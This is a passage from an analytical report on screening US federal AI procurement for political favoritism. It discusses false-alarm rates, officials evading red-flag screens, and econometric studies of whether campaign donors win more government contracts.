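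| The winner advised on the requirements | Dates of its briefings and of each draft | Staff needed technical advice |
| Several bidders offered the same model | Whether they were resellers | The agency had already compared models |
| A modification added a different product | The original scope | The vendor merged two products |

The requirements deserve the most attention. A requirement that matches the wording of a vendor's product page is more suspicious than one that describes a task and is open to any model. The date of the requirements is also crucial, because a feature that only one model has in March may be common by June. The investigator should also ask whether the office could have waited until more models had the feature.

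Of the warning signs that Italy's anticorruption authority collected, scoring bids on several criteria instead of price alone was the most closely associated with risky firms, though the statistical evidence was weak. Agencies can hardly buy AI without scoring quality, so the investigator has to check the documents for which qualities earned points and who chose them.

Decarolis and Giorgiantonio also drew warning signs from court cases. In one case near Naples, bidders had to visit the worksite and deal with a particular official, who passed their names to a local crime clan, which could then discourage them from bidding. An AI purchase could create a similar risk if every vendor had to book a demonstration through the same official.

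There is no established set of steered AI contracts on which to test these signs, so their error rates are unknown.

### False alarms

Even a good screen will produce mostly false alarms if steered contracts are rare. Suppose that officials steered 2% of contracts to a favored firm, and that a screen flags 80% of those and 15% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 contracts, it would flag 16 steered ones and 147 clean ones. If it flagged 40% of clean contracts instead, the false alarms would rise to 392. The 40% rate is plausible for AI because so many honest purchases show the same warning signs.

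| | 15% of clean contracts flagged | 40% of clean contracts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Steered contracts flagged | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Clean contracts flagged | 147 of 980 | 392 of 980 |
| Share of flagged contracts that officials steered | 9.8% | 3.9% |
| Share of unflagged contracts that officials steered | 0.5% | 0.7% |

In general, if p is the share of contracts that officials steered, d the share of those that the screen flags, and f the share of clean contracts that it flags, then:

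share of flagged contracts that officials steered = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With the lower false-alarm rate, a flagged contract is about five times as likely as the average contract to be steered, so it is a sensible place to start. But anyone who accused the supplier because of the flag alone would be wrong nine times out of ten. The share of flagged contracts that are steered also depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. If officials steered 15% of all contracts, nearly half of the flagged ones would be steered.

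Claims about a screen's accuracy can mislead when few contracts are steered. Transparency International Ukraine advertised "90% accuracy" for software that looks for suspicious tenders (*DOZORRO artificial intelligence to find violations in ProZorro*, 2018). If officials steered only 2% of contracts, a screen that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate.

A second screen can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first screen's. If it had the same error rates and also flagged a contract, the chance that officials had steered that contract would rise from about 10% to 37%. A second sign from the same index would add much less, because a single decision to skip competition can cause both signs. Drafts of the specification, or emails between the firm and the office, are more likely to add new information.

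The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what happens after a contract is flagged. *From Fishing to Catching* (de Michele and Cruz Vieyra, 2022) describes a screen that Paraguay's procurement authority uses, which can stop a purchase while it is under way. It was designed to detect situations that the law prohibits. Favoritism is often legal and harder to define, so a federal screen for it should send flagged contracts to a human reviewer and let the purchases continue.

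### Officials who know the rules of the screen

Once officials know which signs count against them, they can avoid those signs and favor the same firm in another way. Volodymyr Flionts, who developed the Ukrainian software, said corrupt officials "easily adapt" to clear criteria. The State Audit Service was using 35 fixed indicators. Flionts's team instead trained its software on about 3,500 tenders that 20 experts had judged without knowing the buyers or the amounts, so officials had no fixed formula to evade. But a supplier cannot easily challenge a score if nobody can explain it.

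In the Italian data, risky firms were slightly less likely to win contracts that officials had declared urgent, although urgency is a well-known excuse for avoiding competition. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio suspect that corrupt officials avoided the label because the authority was watching, and they recommend restricting information about which features it monitors. Their explanation is plausible, but the difference could be due to chance.

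During a dispute with the EU over funding, Hungary's government promised to reduce one warning sign, the share of purchases with a single bid, to below 15%, according to the OECD's *Improving Competitive Practices in Hungary's Public Procurement*. The share in national procedures later fell from 24.8% to 11.7%. *Hungarian inquiry eyes single-bid medical procurement*, a summary of an official inquiry by the law firm Wolf Theiss, lists several causes, including that buyers cancelled tenders with fewer than two bids. A cancelled tender may attract real competition the next time, or a favored firm may get a friendly company to submit a losing bid. The Corruption Research Center Budapest (CRCB, 2026) found that the single-bid rate rose again in 2025 after falling in 2024.

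Honest officials also adapt to scrutiny. Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz (2024), in *Distortion by Audit*, found that Chilean auditors made more than twice as many checks on auctions as on comparable direct purchases, and detected twice as many infractions. After audits, agencies used fewer auctions and competition fell. A federal screen that counted every procedural error could likewise push agencies away from open competition, which has more steps and so more chances for error.

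An official who knew the Favoritism Risk Index could post a public notice, invite bids from everyone and still write requirements that only one AI model meets. To make such evasion harder, auditors could change some of the signs each year and review a random sample of unflagged contracts. The sample would also let them estimate how many steered contracts the screen misses.

### Contracts with low scores

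A contract can have a low score even if officials favored a firm, because the favoritism occurred at a stage the index does not cover or because part of the contract's record is missing. Fazekas and colleagues warn that in technical fields such as IT, early design choices can favor a supplier while the tender itself looks regular. Money can also reach a firm through an older contract. If the Pentagon carried out Deputy Secretary Feinberg's "Funding Palantir" memo through contracts Palantir had won in open competition, the index could rate those contracts low-risk.

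The number of bidders can also be misleading. If three resellers offer the same AI model, the database will show three bids, even though the agency may have chosen the model before any of them bid.

In other markets, firms submit cover bids, which they intend to lose so that a chosen rival appears to have won a contest. *Recurrent losers* (Villamil and Kertész, 2026) looks for cover bids in about 200,000 public works contracts in the Philippines by searching for pairs of firms in which one beat the other more often than chance would predict if every bidder in a tender were equally likely to win. For example, if two firms meet in six tenders with one other bidder each time, the first firm has a 1 in 729 chance of winning all six. Two of the three offices that investigators had referred for bid rigging ranked among the twelve with the most such patterns in 2023–2025.

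The method would be hard to use on frontier AI. It only tests pairs of firms that have competed against each other at least three times, and federal agencies hold few open contests between the same AI companies. The test also doesn't account for differences in quality, so it could flag a firm that keeps beating the same rivals because its model is better, even without collusion.

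## Comparing donors with other firms

A screen can point to contracts worth reading, but it can't show whether donors do better than they would have without donating. The simplest way to try to find out is to divide the value of firms' contracts by their political spending. *The Market for Political Influence*, a working paper that matches lobbying clients to federal suppliers, reports that firms that lobbied received $63 in federal contracts for every $1 they spent on lobbying between 2008 and 2014. The paper attributes this ratio partly to selection, meaning that firms that lobby differ from firms that don't. For example, Lockheed Martin lobbied, but the Pentagon would still have needed its fighter jets if it had stopped.

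Researchers need to compare a donor's sales to the government with what the same firm would have sold without the donation. Nobody can observe the latter, so they estimate it from other firms' sales or from the same firm's sales at other times.

### Fixed effects, matching and difference-in-differences

A regression estimates how an outcome changes with donations while holding other measured factors constant. A typical version is:

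y_it = α_i + τ_t + βD_it + γX_it + e_it

- y_it is the outcome for firm i in period t, such as its contract sales.
- D_it is the firm's donations, and β is the change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit rise in them.
- α_i is a firm fixed effect, a separate constant for each firm that absorbs everything about it that stays the same, such as its founder's politics.
- τ_t is a period fixed effect, which absorbs anything that affects all firms equally, such as a larger federal budget.
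- X_it stands for other measured factors, such as earlier sales, and γ for their weights.
- e_it is everything else.

Suppose a large firm sells $100 million in years when it doesn't donate and $102 million in years when it does, while a small firm never donates and sells $10 million a year. If both firms have the same number of years without a donation, sales average $102 million with a donation and $55 million without one, a gap of $47 million. Adding a firm fixed effect compares the large firm only with itself, which reduces the gap to $2 million.

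Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, found a similar drop in their estimate for House votes from 1978 to 1994. With ordinary controls for party and district, members who received an extra $50,000 from labor unions' PACs voted with the U.S. Chamber of Commerce about 6 percentage points less often. Adding a fixed effect for each member shrank that estimate to almost nothing, because unions had mostly been giving to members who already agreed with them.

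Fixed effects do not control for changes in the firm itself, such as when an AI company releases a much better model in the same year that its executives donate more.

Matching pairs each donor with a non-donor of similar size, industry and earlier sales, and drops firms without a close counterpart. This avoids comparing Lockheed with a small software company, but it accounts only for features the researcher has measured. Two AI firms can have the same revenue and security approvals while one has a far better model.

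Difference-in-differences compares the change in one group with the change in another. It assumes that without the donations, or whatever else sets the groups apart, both would have changed in parallel. The result can depend on whether changes are measured in dollars or percentages. Suppose average sales rise from $10 million to $15 million among donors and from $4 million to $6 million among other firms. Donors' sales grew by $3 million more than other firms' sales, but both groups grew by 50%. Researchers often use logarithms, which compare percentage changes, because a few huge contracts would otherwise dominate the result.

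*Barbarians on Capitol Hill* (Brogaard, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines matching with difference-in-differences to study federal contractors owned by private equity funds. These firms won more contracts than similar firms, but also had longer delays and larger cost overruns. Comparing performance in this way would also be valuable in a study of donors. If donors won more work and then performed worse than their rivals, product quality would be a less convincing explanation for their success.

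### Witko's study of 367 firms

The political scientist Christopher Witko published the first widely cited study of donations and federal contracts, *Campaign Contributions, Access, and Government Contracting* (2011). He followed 367 firms with PACs between 1979 and 2006 and controlled for their reputation and contracting history. An extra $201,220 in contributions was associated with 107 more contracts than otherwise expected. The Sunlight Foundation's *Campaign contributions help companies get more federal contracts, study finds* (2012) valued those contracts at about $5.3 million, based on the 2006 average of $49,800 per contract. The foundation, which campaigned for open government, assumed a 10% profit margin and concluded that contributions paid back more than double their cost.

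That conclusion holds only if the donations caused the whole association. Witko's controls make this more plausible than it would be for a raw ratio, but a firm growing for other reasons could still have given more and won more. He also counted contracts instead of adding up their value, so the $5.3 million depends on the extra contracts being of average size. Because every firm in the sample had a PAC, the study mainly compares larger donors with smaller ones.

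Witko found that past contracting relationships mattered more than campaign contributions in contract awards, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Influence of corporate campaign contributions in government contract award decisions*. Witko also found no sign that defense contracting was more political than other contracting, and it may have been less so, though later studies give reasons to doubt that.

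### The surge in defense spending after 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the war in Afghanistan caused a sudden rise in military spending, with defense contracts growing from $170 billion in fiscal 2002 to $212 billion in fiscal 2003. *The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2023) examines which firms gained. No company could have lobbied or donated in expectation of the attacks, so studying this surge avoids the common problem that firms give more when they expect new contracts.

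The economists compared firms' defense contracts before and after the surge. Contracts grew by 47% for firms that lobbied and by 11% for other firms, as Ağca and Igan explain in ProMarket. If the two groups had started at the same level, the lobbying firms would have ended about a third higher (1.47 / 1.11 = 1.32), which matches the main estimate in the published paper. Contracts grew by 40% for firms that contributed to campaigns and by 12% for other firms.

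A typical firm, with $1.9 million in defense contracts before the surge, received about $660,000 more if it lobbied than if it did not. Ağca and Igan call this a sizable return because it equals 5% of even the largest lobbying budget in their data, $13.5 million. But the $660,000 is revenue, so a firm that spent $13.5 million to get it would have lost most of its money. The calculation also compares a typical firm's gain with the biggest lobbyist's spending, so it is a poor measure of what lobbying was worth to either.

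The surge was unexpected, but which firms lobbied was not random. Firms with spare factories might have been able to afford lobbyists and to expand quickly for a war. But Ağca and Igan found that the gains were concentrated among lobbying firms that were smaller or performed worse, and in contracts that received less scrutiny. This is evidence against merit as the main explanation. It doesn't exclude the more innocent explanation that lobbyists know how the Pentagon buys and help their clients write better bids. The 2022 working-paper version of *The Lion's Share* acknowledges that the data cannot rule this out, and according to the published abstract, they "do not allow identification of a causal link".

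Ağca and Igan's (2015) draft of *The Lion's Share* made stronger claims than the later version. It stated that causality ran from political connections to contracts, and it put the advantage of lobbying firms at 92%, far above the later estimate of about a third. It found no similar gain from lobbying among firms that sold only to civilian agencies, whose budgets had not surged. Only about 2% of the defense suppliers in its data had made campaign contributions, and contributions had no significant effect once the draft included firm and year fixed effects. The evidence on contributions is therefore weaker than the evidence on lobbying.

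Federal AI spending has also surged, so a researcher could repeat the design with AI suppliers whose executives had or had not donated before the surge, and use cybersecurity contracts as the comparison. However, an AI executive who gave money in 2025 could easily have expected the government to buy more AI, whereas the contributions that Ağca and Igan linked to the 2003 contracts came from the 2000 election, before anyone could have foreseen the war.

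### Donations and the Favoritism Risk Index

Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs studied how donors win contracts as well as how much they win. Their Favoritism Risk Index mostly measures how closed a purchase was before the award. They took 440,987 of the large contracts from 2004 to 2015 that underlie the index and tested whether suppliers' donations were associated with higher scores. For each contract, they added up the supplier's donations in the current two-year congressional term and the previous one.

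Their main model has fixed effects for the buying office, the state, the industry and the term, so it compares contracts that are alike in these respects. It also controls for the contract's value, its pricing method, whether it was for a commercial product and whether GSA, the central purchasing agency, ran the purchase. The table gives results in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. The last column gives the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if there were no real association. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if that probability is below 5%.

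| Comparison | Difference in the index | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any donation, against none | 0.04 | 8.7% |
| $5 million in donations, against $1,000 | 0.27 | 0.1% |
| Large donations to the president's party | 0.21 | 2.8% |
| Large donations to the opposition | 0.09 | 36.4% |
| Extra association for any donation in executive departments | 0.13 | 0.6% |
| Extra association for large donations to the president's party in executive departments | 0.32 | 5.6% |

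A rise of 0.27 standard deviations is modest. If scores followed a bell curve, it would move a contract from the middle of the ranking to about the 61st percentile. The paper's abstract and conclusion give a similar figure for a rise from $10,000 to $5 million, but the model's coefficient gives only 0.20 for that range. The 0.27 is for a rise from $1,000 to $5 million.

The comparison is also between large and small donors. In the same model, firms that gave less than about $11,400 had lower scores than firms that gave nothing, and a firm that gave $5 million scored only about 0.19 higher than non-donors. If donations simply bought favors, small donors should have scored at least as high as non-donors, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

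The association was stronger in politicised agencies. In executive departments, which are closest to the president and include the Defense Department, donors' contracts scored about 0.05 higher than those of non-donors. In more independent agencies they scored about 0.08 lower. The model compares contracts within each office, so offices that routinely avoid competition cannot explain this result. A rival explanation would have to account for why donors' contracts score higher than other firms' in departments but lower in more independent agencies. Fazekas and colleagues report that their findings held when they excluded defense agencies, which suggests that specialised weapons makers do not explain the difference.

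An agency's formal structure shows only part of its exposure to politics. The researchers describe how a White House official under President George W. Bush urged appointees at GSA to use its resources for political ends. Only GSA's Public Buildings Service responded, and appointees held two of its three top posts. An investigator should therefore check who runs the particular office that bought the AI product.

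### What the model leaves out

The contract-level model has no firm fixed effects. It compares different firms that sell to the same office, so it cannot separate the effect of a firm's donations from the effects of the firm's other lasting features. For example, a firm with a unique product may have many sole-source contracts and also well-paid staff who give more to politicians. The model would link donations to sole-source contracts even if no official knew about the donations.

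Fazekas and colleagues tried to address this by repeating the analysis on contracts matched by value, term, state and buying office, none of which describes the supplier. They also controlled for the firm's earlier federal sales, which they admit are a poor measure of its total revenue, and left out services and research contracts, which agencies often tailor to one supplier. The results held up each time, which makes a simple error less likely. But a firm fixed effect would be a stronger test, because it would show whether the same firm's contracts became more closed after its donations rose.

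The donations also come from the firms' employees, not the firms themselves. The study adds up employees' gifts to federal candidates and parties. The law caps such gifts, so a total of $5 million usually requires a large workforce or many wealthy managers, and the measure partly reflects the size of the company. It excludes gifts to super PACs, so it would miss Greg Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc.

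Some evidence suggests that employees' gifts reflect their employer's interests. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) describes research which found that corporate executives and directors give members of Congress 11% more once those members join a committee that matters to the donor's company. It also cites work which found that employees give disproportionately to candidates whom their company's PAC supports. An executive's gift is therefore a better proxy for a gift from the firm than a junior engineer's gift is.

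Fazekas and colleagues describe the effect as largely partisan, but their test does not support this. Large donations to the president's party had a significant association with the index (0.21) and large donations to the opposition did not (0.09), but the estimates are too imprecise to tell apart. A gap that large would arise by chance 47% of the time if both kinds of donation had the same association. When the researchers used the amount given instead of broad categories, the estimate for opposition donations was slightly larger. About half of the donor firms gave similar sums to both sides, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The results fit the idea that donations buy a general "entry ticket" to politics about as well as the idea that the president's party rewards its donors.

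Timing is another problem, because some donations in the current term may have come after the agency signed the contract. The researchers accept that contracts may lead to donations, as well as donations to contracts, and say that their theory allows for mutual favors. That is reasonable for a theory of favoritism, but it does not support a claim that a payment changed a particular award.

### Crowding above the $12.5 million threshold

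To find out how donors might gain, Fazekas and colleagues looked at a rule on approvals. During the period they studied, noncompetitive contracts above $12.5 million needed the approval of a senior official, who was often a political appointee. (The threshold is now $20 million.) An appointee who wanted to help a donor might have pressed staff to raise a contract's value just enough to require the appointee's approval.

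The researchers sorted contracts worth between $5 million and $20 million into bands of $25,000, separately for donors to the president's party and for other firms, and drew a smooth curve through each group's counts. Only the donors had more contracts between $12.5 million and $13 million than expected from the curve. Neither group had an excess at $650,000, where noncompetitive purchases needed extra approval but usually not from an appointee.

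This is the study's most interesting result, because people who want to avoid scrutiny normally keep contracts below an approval threshold. A preference for round numbers would not explain it either, unless only donors had that preference. The crowding doesn't show who chose the contract's value or why. The approval rule covers only noncompetitive contracts, so it would help to know whether those account for the excess.

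The second part of the test compared index scores on either side of the threshold. Scores were 0.09 standard deviations lower above the threshold for non-donors, but only 0.02 lower for donors. The researchers interpret this as appointees scrutinising donors less. But the drop for non-donors was not statistically significant at the usual level, and the estimate for donors is too uncertain to rule out an equal drop. The comparison also included contracts worth more than $100 million, which are far above the threshold.

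The crowding further undermines this second comparison, because comparing cases on either side of a threshold works only if they are alike apart from the rule that changes there. If someone moved donors' contracts above $12.5 million, the contracts above the threshold differ from those below it for reasons other than the approval. Fazekas and colleagues recognise this and say the comparison cannot support a causal claim.

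### Why a coefficient of 4.6 is not a return

The same study's analysis of total sales did use firm fixed effects, comparing terms in which a firm's employees donated with terms in which they did not. The coefficient on making any donation was 4.608. Because the outcome is the logarithm of revenue, this corresponds to multiplying revenue by e^4.608, or about 100. Taken literally, this estimate implies that a firm with $1 million in federal sales would reach $100 million in a term when one employee gave a candidate a few hundred dollars.

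A hundredfold increase in sales is not believable, and the estimate may come from how the study handled zeros. Many suppliers probably won nothing in some terms, and zero has no logarithm, so researchers commonly add $1 to every amount first. On that scale, going from nothing to $1 million is a rise of 13.8. If this is how the study treated zeros, the coefficient could be 4.6 because firms were 33 percentage points more likely to win a $1 million contract in terms when they donated, even if no firm's sales grew a hundredfold. If the researchers had recorded revenue in thousands of dollars before adding 1, the same contracts would have given a coefficient of 2.3, or a tenfold rise. A coefficient that depends this heavily on the unit of measurement cannot be a rate of return.

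It is also unclear whether donations lead to contracts or contracts lead to donations. The model uses donations and revenue from the same two-year term, so a firm may have won a contract in the first month of the term and then hired staff who donated in the last. A growing company has more employees, which makes it more likely that at least one will donate. The result supports only the conclusion that firms tend to win more federal work in the terms when their employees donate.

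### Why firms give so little

Employees donated in only 14% of the firm-terms in the Fazekas data. If donations multiplied sales a hundredfold, or even doubled a firm's money, nearly every contractor would donate. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, and Ansolabehere and colleagues made it famous. They estimated that defense contractors and people associated with them gave $13.2 million to candidates and parties in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defense contracts, or roughly $10,000 for every dollar donated.

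Legal limits did not hold donors back. Only 4% of PAC contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the maximum of $10,000, and 40% of the 500 largest US companies had no PAC. In an ordinary market, high returns would attract more money until those returns fell. Ansolabehere and colleagues concluded that most political giving is closer to charity than to investment. In their view, people give because they care about politics and can afford to.

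Their argument is a strong reason to distrust estimates of enormous returns, but it applies less well to contracts than to laws. Their tests concerned votes in Congress, where a donor has to influence many members who also answer to voters and parties. A procurement decision may depend on a few officials and benefit a single firm. They accept that corporate PACs, unlike most individuals, may earn a reasonable return on a small investment, or may be paying for access. If the first gift gets a firm a meeting and the next ten add nothing, the firm could gain a lot from donating and still have no reason to donate more.

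Chamon and Kaplan (2013) argue in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* that donations are only the visible part of political influence. In their model, an interest group can also threaten to fund a politician's opponent, and if the threat works, no money changes hands. This would be a problem for every study in this section, since a firm that won favors through threats would count as a non-donor and make donors look less successful by comparison.

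Bombardini and Trebbi instead add up everything that large companies spend on influence, including lobbying, politically motivated charity and the value of their connections. For companies in the S&P 500 index in 2015–16, the total averaged about $7 million, or 0.05% of revenue. That is still small, but the median of $2.6 million was about a quarter of a typical chief executive's pay. They also cite Elon Musk, who gained extraordinary power over federal agencies after spending about $288 million on the 2024 election, roughly 0.25% of the combined revenue of Tesla and SpaceX. One case cannot establish what companies generally gain from political spending, but it shows that a tiny share of a company's revenue can be a very large sum in politics.

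The recent gifts from AI executives hardly fit Tullock's puzzle. Adjusted for inflation, Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. was about as much as Ansolabehere and colleagues counted in contributions from all defense contractors in 2000. It was an eighth of the $200 million ceiling on OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and more than 12 times what the department had obligated at signing. It would have been a poor investment if that agreement were the only return. If the gift had a business motive, it was more likely to influence federal AI policy, which affects all of OpenAI's revenue.

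## Using close elections

Firms choose whether to donate, and whatever leads them to donate may also help them win contracts. But a firm can't choose whether its candidate wins or loses by 200 votes. Researchers can therefore compare firms whose candidate barely won with firms whose candidate barely lost. Both groups donated to a serious contender, and something close to luck decided whose candidate took office.

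The comparison is a regression discontinuity, a design that compares cases just above and just below a cutoff. The cutoff here is a vote margin of zero. Let M be a candidate's margin, which is negative for losers, and let Y be the value of the government contracts that the candidate's donors later receive. The effect of winning, τ, is the difference between expected contracts just above the cutoff and just below it:

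τ = lim(m↓0) E[Y | M = m] − lim(m↑0) E[Y | M = m]

Suppose donors later receive an average of $5.1 million in contracts if their candidate won by 10 points and $0.9 million if the candidate lost by 10. Popular candidates may attract successful firms, which could explain much of the $4.2 million gap without any favors. If contracts also rise by $200,000 with each extra point of margin among both winners' and losers' donors, straight lines fitted to the two groups reach $3.1 million and $2.9 million at a margin of zero, so winning added only $200,000.

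That $200,000 is what a donor gains when its candidate wins. It isn't the return on giving another dollar, because the comparison averages over large and small donors and leaves out firms that gave nothing. Researchers can come closer to measuring the effect of the amount given by studying changes in legal contribution limits, as they have in Colombia.

The difference can also combine reward with punishment, since a new mayor might cut off firms that funded the losing candidate.

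### Assumptions and checks

Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson (2014), in *The Spoils of Victory*, applied the design to Brazil's 2006 elections for the lower house of Congress. Their data covered 7,375 firms that donated to 1,504 candidates. In these elections, a formula divides the seats among party coalitions, and each coalition's seats go to its candidates with the most personal votes. A loser's margin is therefore the number of votes separating them from the winner with the fewest votes in the same coalition.

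The design assumes that, apart from the effect of winning, donors' expected contracts change smoothly as the margin passes through zero. Nobody can test this directly, but researchers can look for signs that it is false.

Researchers first have to choose a bandwidth, the range of margins to include. A narrow bandwidth keeps the two groups alike but leaves few cases, while with a wide one the result depends more on fitting the right line or curve to the data. Boas and colleagues used bandwidths of 25,000 votes for a straight line, 40,000 for a line that gives more weight to the closest races, and 100,000 for a curve. Standard formulas for choosing the bandwidth gave a wider range for the straight line, which would have strengthened the results but made the two groups less alike.

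The next check is whether the groups already differed before the election. Boas and colleagues compared 33 characteristics of candidates and firms, including the firms' earlier contracts and total donations. In each sample, at most one difference was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. They also checked whether an unusually large number of candidates had barely won, as could happen if someone had rigged the count, and found no excess.

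Placebo cutoffs are false thresholds at which no effect should appear. A candidate who wins by 7,501 votes has no more power than one who wins by 7,499. Boas and colleagues repeated the analysis at 7,500 and 15,000 votes on either side of zero. All four estimates were much smaller than the estimate at the real cutoff, and none was statistically significant.

### Brazilian deputies and public works

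The researchers compared federal spending on donors' contracts from January 2008 to September 2010, leaving out 2007 because the previous Congress had written that year's budget. Construction and other public-works firms gained when a candidate they had funded from the ruling Workers' Party (PT) won a seat.

| Method | Margins included | PT candidates | Extra contracts per donor firm | Multiple of the average donation |
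|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25,000 votes | 45 | R$138,601 | 16 |
| Line weighted towards the closest races | 40,000 votes | 68 | R$147,249 | 14 |
| Curve | 100,000 votes | 112 | R$346,267 | 39 |

The gains range from about $74,000 to $185,000. Punishment is an unlikely explanation, because a PT candidate who narrowly lost was beaten by someone on the same list, often a party colleague.

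The multiples measure revenue, not profit. If a firm earned 10% on its contracts, extra revenue of 14 times its donation would bring in profit of 1.4 times the donation. If it had expected an even race, its expected profit when it donated would have been half that, or 0.7 times the donation, because its candidate might lose. But the figures cover only 33 months of a four-year term, and a donor might gain in ways that don't appear in federal contract data.

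The amounts are also uncertain. The researchers added R$1 to each candidate's average, took logarithms, and then converted the results back into money. Their published coefficients imply that the typical figure for donors to losing PT candidates was only R$4 to R$24, presumably because many of these firms had no contracts. The size of the effect depends heavily on how the method treats zeros, as does the coefficient of 4.6 in the study by Fazekas and colleagues. The evidence that victory helped donors is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular multiple.

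An earlier version of the paper, *The Spoils of Victory* (Boas, Hidalgo and Richardson, 2011), put the gain at R$147,000, or 8.5 times the donation. One of the published estimates of the gain is almost the same, so the multiple rose mainly because the estimated donation fell from about R$17,300 to R$10,500.

Boas and colleagues detected no gain for public-works donors to the PT's allies in government. They argue that the PT kept the most lucrative spending for its own deputies instead of using it to hold the coalition together. However, the estimates for allied parties are too imprecise to rule out a large gain. The difference between the PT and its allies was statistically significant at the 5% level under only one of the three methods.

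The researchers also looked at how a deputy might help a donor. Another party ran the Transportation Ministry, but a PT member directed its highway spending. The press reported that he was close to a PT deputy who had barely won in 2006. One of that deputy's donors later received about four times as much in federal contracts as before, and another received about six times as much, almost all of it from the highway agency. But this is only one example.

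Boas and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove the donations themselves mattered. A winning deputy might have helped the same firms even if they had given nothing. The researchers found no comparable gain among firms that had funded only other candidates, which makes this less likely. But a donation might simply reflect an existing friendship between the deputy and the donor.

### Narrowly elected mayors

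A mayor is a better analogy for a US president than a member of Congress, because mayors appoint the officials who write specifications and run purchases. Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto (2026) studied Brazil's 2008 and 2012 mayoral elections in *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections*, a University of Nottingham working paper. They had contract data for six of Brazil's 27 states (counting the federal district) for the 2008 election and eight for the 2012 election, and their data included 6,322 donor firms. Brazil banned corporate donations in 2015.

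Firms that had funded a narrow loser had about a 41% chance of winning a municipal contract in the next three years. The chance was 15 percentage points higher for firms that had funded a narrow winner. This gap did not exist before the election, was widest in the second year of the mayor's term, and faded after the term ended, as one would expect if the mayor's power caused it.

The main estimate uses races with margins of up to about 20 points, many of which were not close. Halving that bandwidth gives almost the same estimate, 14 points, but it is no longer statistically significant. The paper also reports that donors to winners received contracts about 72% larger than donors to losers did. This evidence is weaker, because the estimate is imprecise and excludes firms that won no contracts. If a candidate's victory brings contracts to donors that would otherwise have had none, the two groups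 being compared are no longer alike.

Firms that had sold the winning campaign goods or services, such as fuel or leaflets, did about as well as donors. Their chance of a contract rose by 12 percentage points, or 38%. They may have offered the campaign a discount in the hope of later work, or the candidate may have learned that they were reliable. An investigator who looks only at donations would miss these relationships.

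Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto also compared donations by the same firm in different municipalities. They found no sign that firms received larger contracts where they had given more. A donation may therefore establish a relationship, but its size may not affect the value of the firm's contracts.

The results may not apply far beyond small Brazilian towns. Only about 22% of the municipalities had a race within five points, and those that did tended to be smaller and have smaller budgets. The records also don't show which firms bid and lost, so they can't rule out that donors to winners bid more often because they expected a fair hearing or a favor.

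*Returns to Political Contribution in Housing Markets* (Yu, 2020), a preliminary paper on US mayors, estimates that giving about $1,000 to a narrowly elected mayor raised a developer's sales of new construction by 12%. This evidence concerns regulation rather than procurement. Local officials control building permits, so a mayor could plausibly help a developer without the city buying anything.

### US federal contracts

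The main US evidence comes from a project that changed its design between the drafts and publication. In the 2016 draft, *Political Influence and Government Investment*, Brogaard, Denes and Duchin matched 931 listed companies to about $1 trillion in federal contracts from 2001 to 2010. For House and Senate races with margins below 5%, they counted the winners each company's PAC had funded and subtracted the losers it had funded. A company whose PAC funded three candidates in these races, two of whom won, would score 1.

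The table shows how one extra net winner changed a company's outcomes. The 2015 figures come from an earlier draft, *Political Connections, Incentives and Innovation* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2015).

| Outcome | 2015 draft | 2016 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Awards | 1.7% more likely to receive a contract; contracts 6.7% larger at signing | 2.0% more likely to receive more contract money; $11.7 million more at signing |
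| Competition | 1.3% to 1.8% more likely to win contracts with less competition | 1.6% more likely to win noncompetitive contracts; 1.9% more likely to face fewer bids |
| Renegotiation | 2.0% more likely to gain a higher price; 1.8% more likely to gain extra time | 1.9% more likely to gain a higher price; 2.7% more likely to gain extra time |

The $11.7 million is the rise in a company's total awards over two years, according to the results section of the 2016 draft. The draft's introduction describes it as the amount by which contracts were larger, but it can't be the rise for each contract, since the average contract was worth only $4.0 million at signing. Renegotiation brought in an extra $26.6 million, more than twice as much.

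Members of Congress on spending committees appeared to matter most. In the 2016 draft, an extra net winner on the appropriations, budget or infrastructure committees made a company 7.2% more likely to receive more contract money, compared with 2.0% for the average member. The figures for renegotiation were 9.9% and 2.5%.

The drafts' measure has a weakness. Companies funded an average of 0.8 more narrow winners than narrow losers, when the average should have been near zero if close races were coin tosses. If companies could pick the winner 55% of the time, a company that funded 40 candidates in close races would have four more winners than losers on average, while one that funded 10 would have one more. The score would then partly reflect how many candidates a company could afford to support. The researchers control for company size and report similar results without the 2002 elections,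 when the imbalance was by far the largest. These steps reduce the problem but may not remove it.

The published version, *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (2021), relies on a different source of chance, the sudden deaths and resignations of local politicians. Brogaard, Denes and colleagues found that politically connected firms bid low at first and later renegotiated the amounts, deadlines and incentives in their contracts. The results held across industries and types of contract. The published abstract omits the drafts' claim that influential firms win more contracts, so the figures in the table are best treated as provisional.

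A sudden death is a good natural experiment because it has little to do with any firm's prospects. A resignation may be a worse one, since a scandal that forces a politician out could also damage the firms connected to that politician.

*Getting Around the Lowest-Bidder Rule?* (2020), a note from Duchin's university, Boston College, describes the low bids as a way to appear fair. The firms may simply have underbid their rivals because they expected to raise their prices later. In either case, the purchase could look competitive when the contract was awarded. The Favoritism Risk Index would probably miss such a contract, because it gives almost no weight to later modifications. An investigator would need to track the price from the first bid to the last modification and compare the increases with those on similar contracts held by firms without political ties.

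Low opening prices are common in federal AI deals, but they are weak evidence of this pattern, because firms with very different relationships with the administration all offered them. Software companies also use cheap trials to win private customers. A later price rise would be more suspicious if officials accepted it from a politically connected firm but refused it from the others.

### Stock prices and the size of the effect

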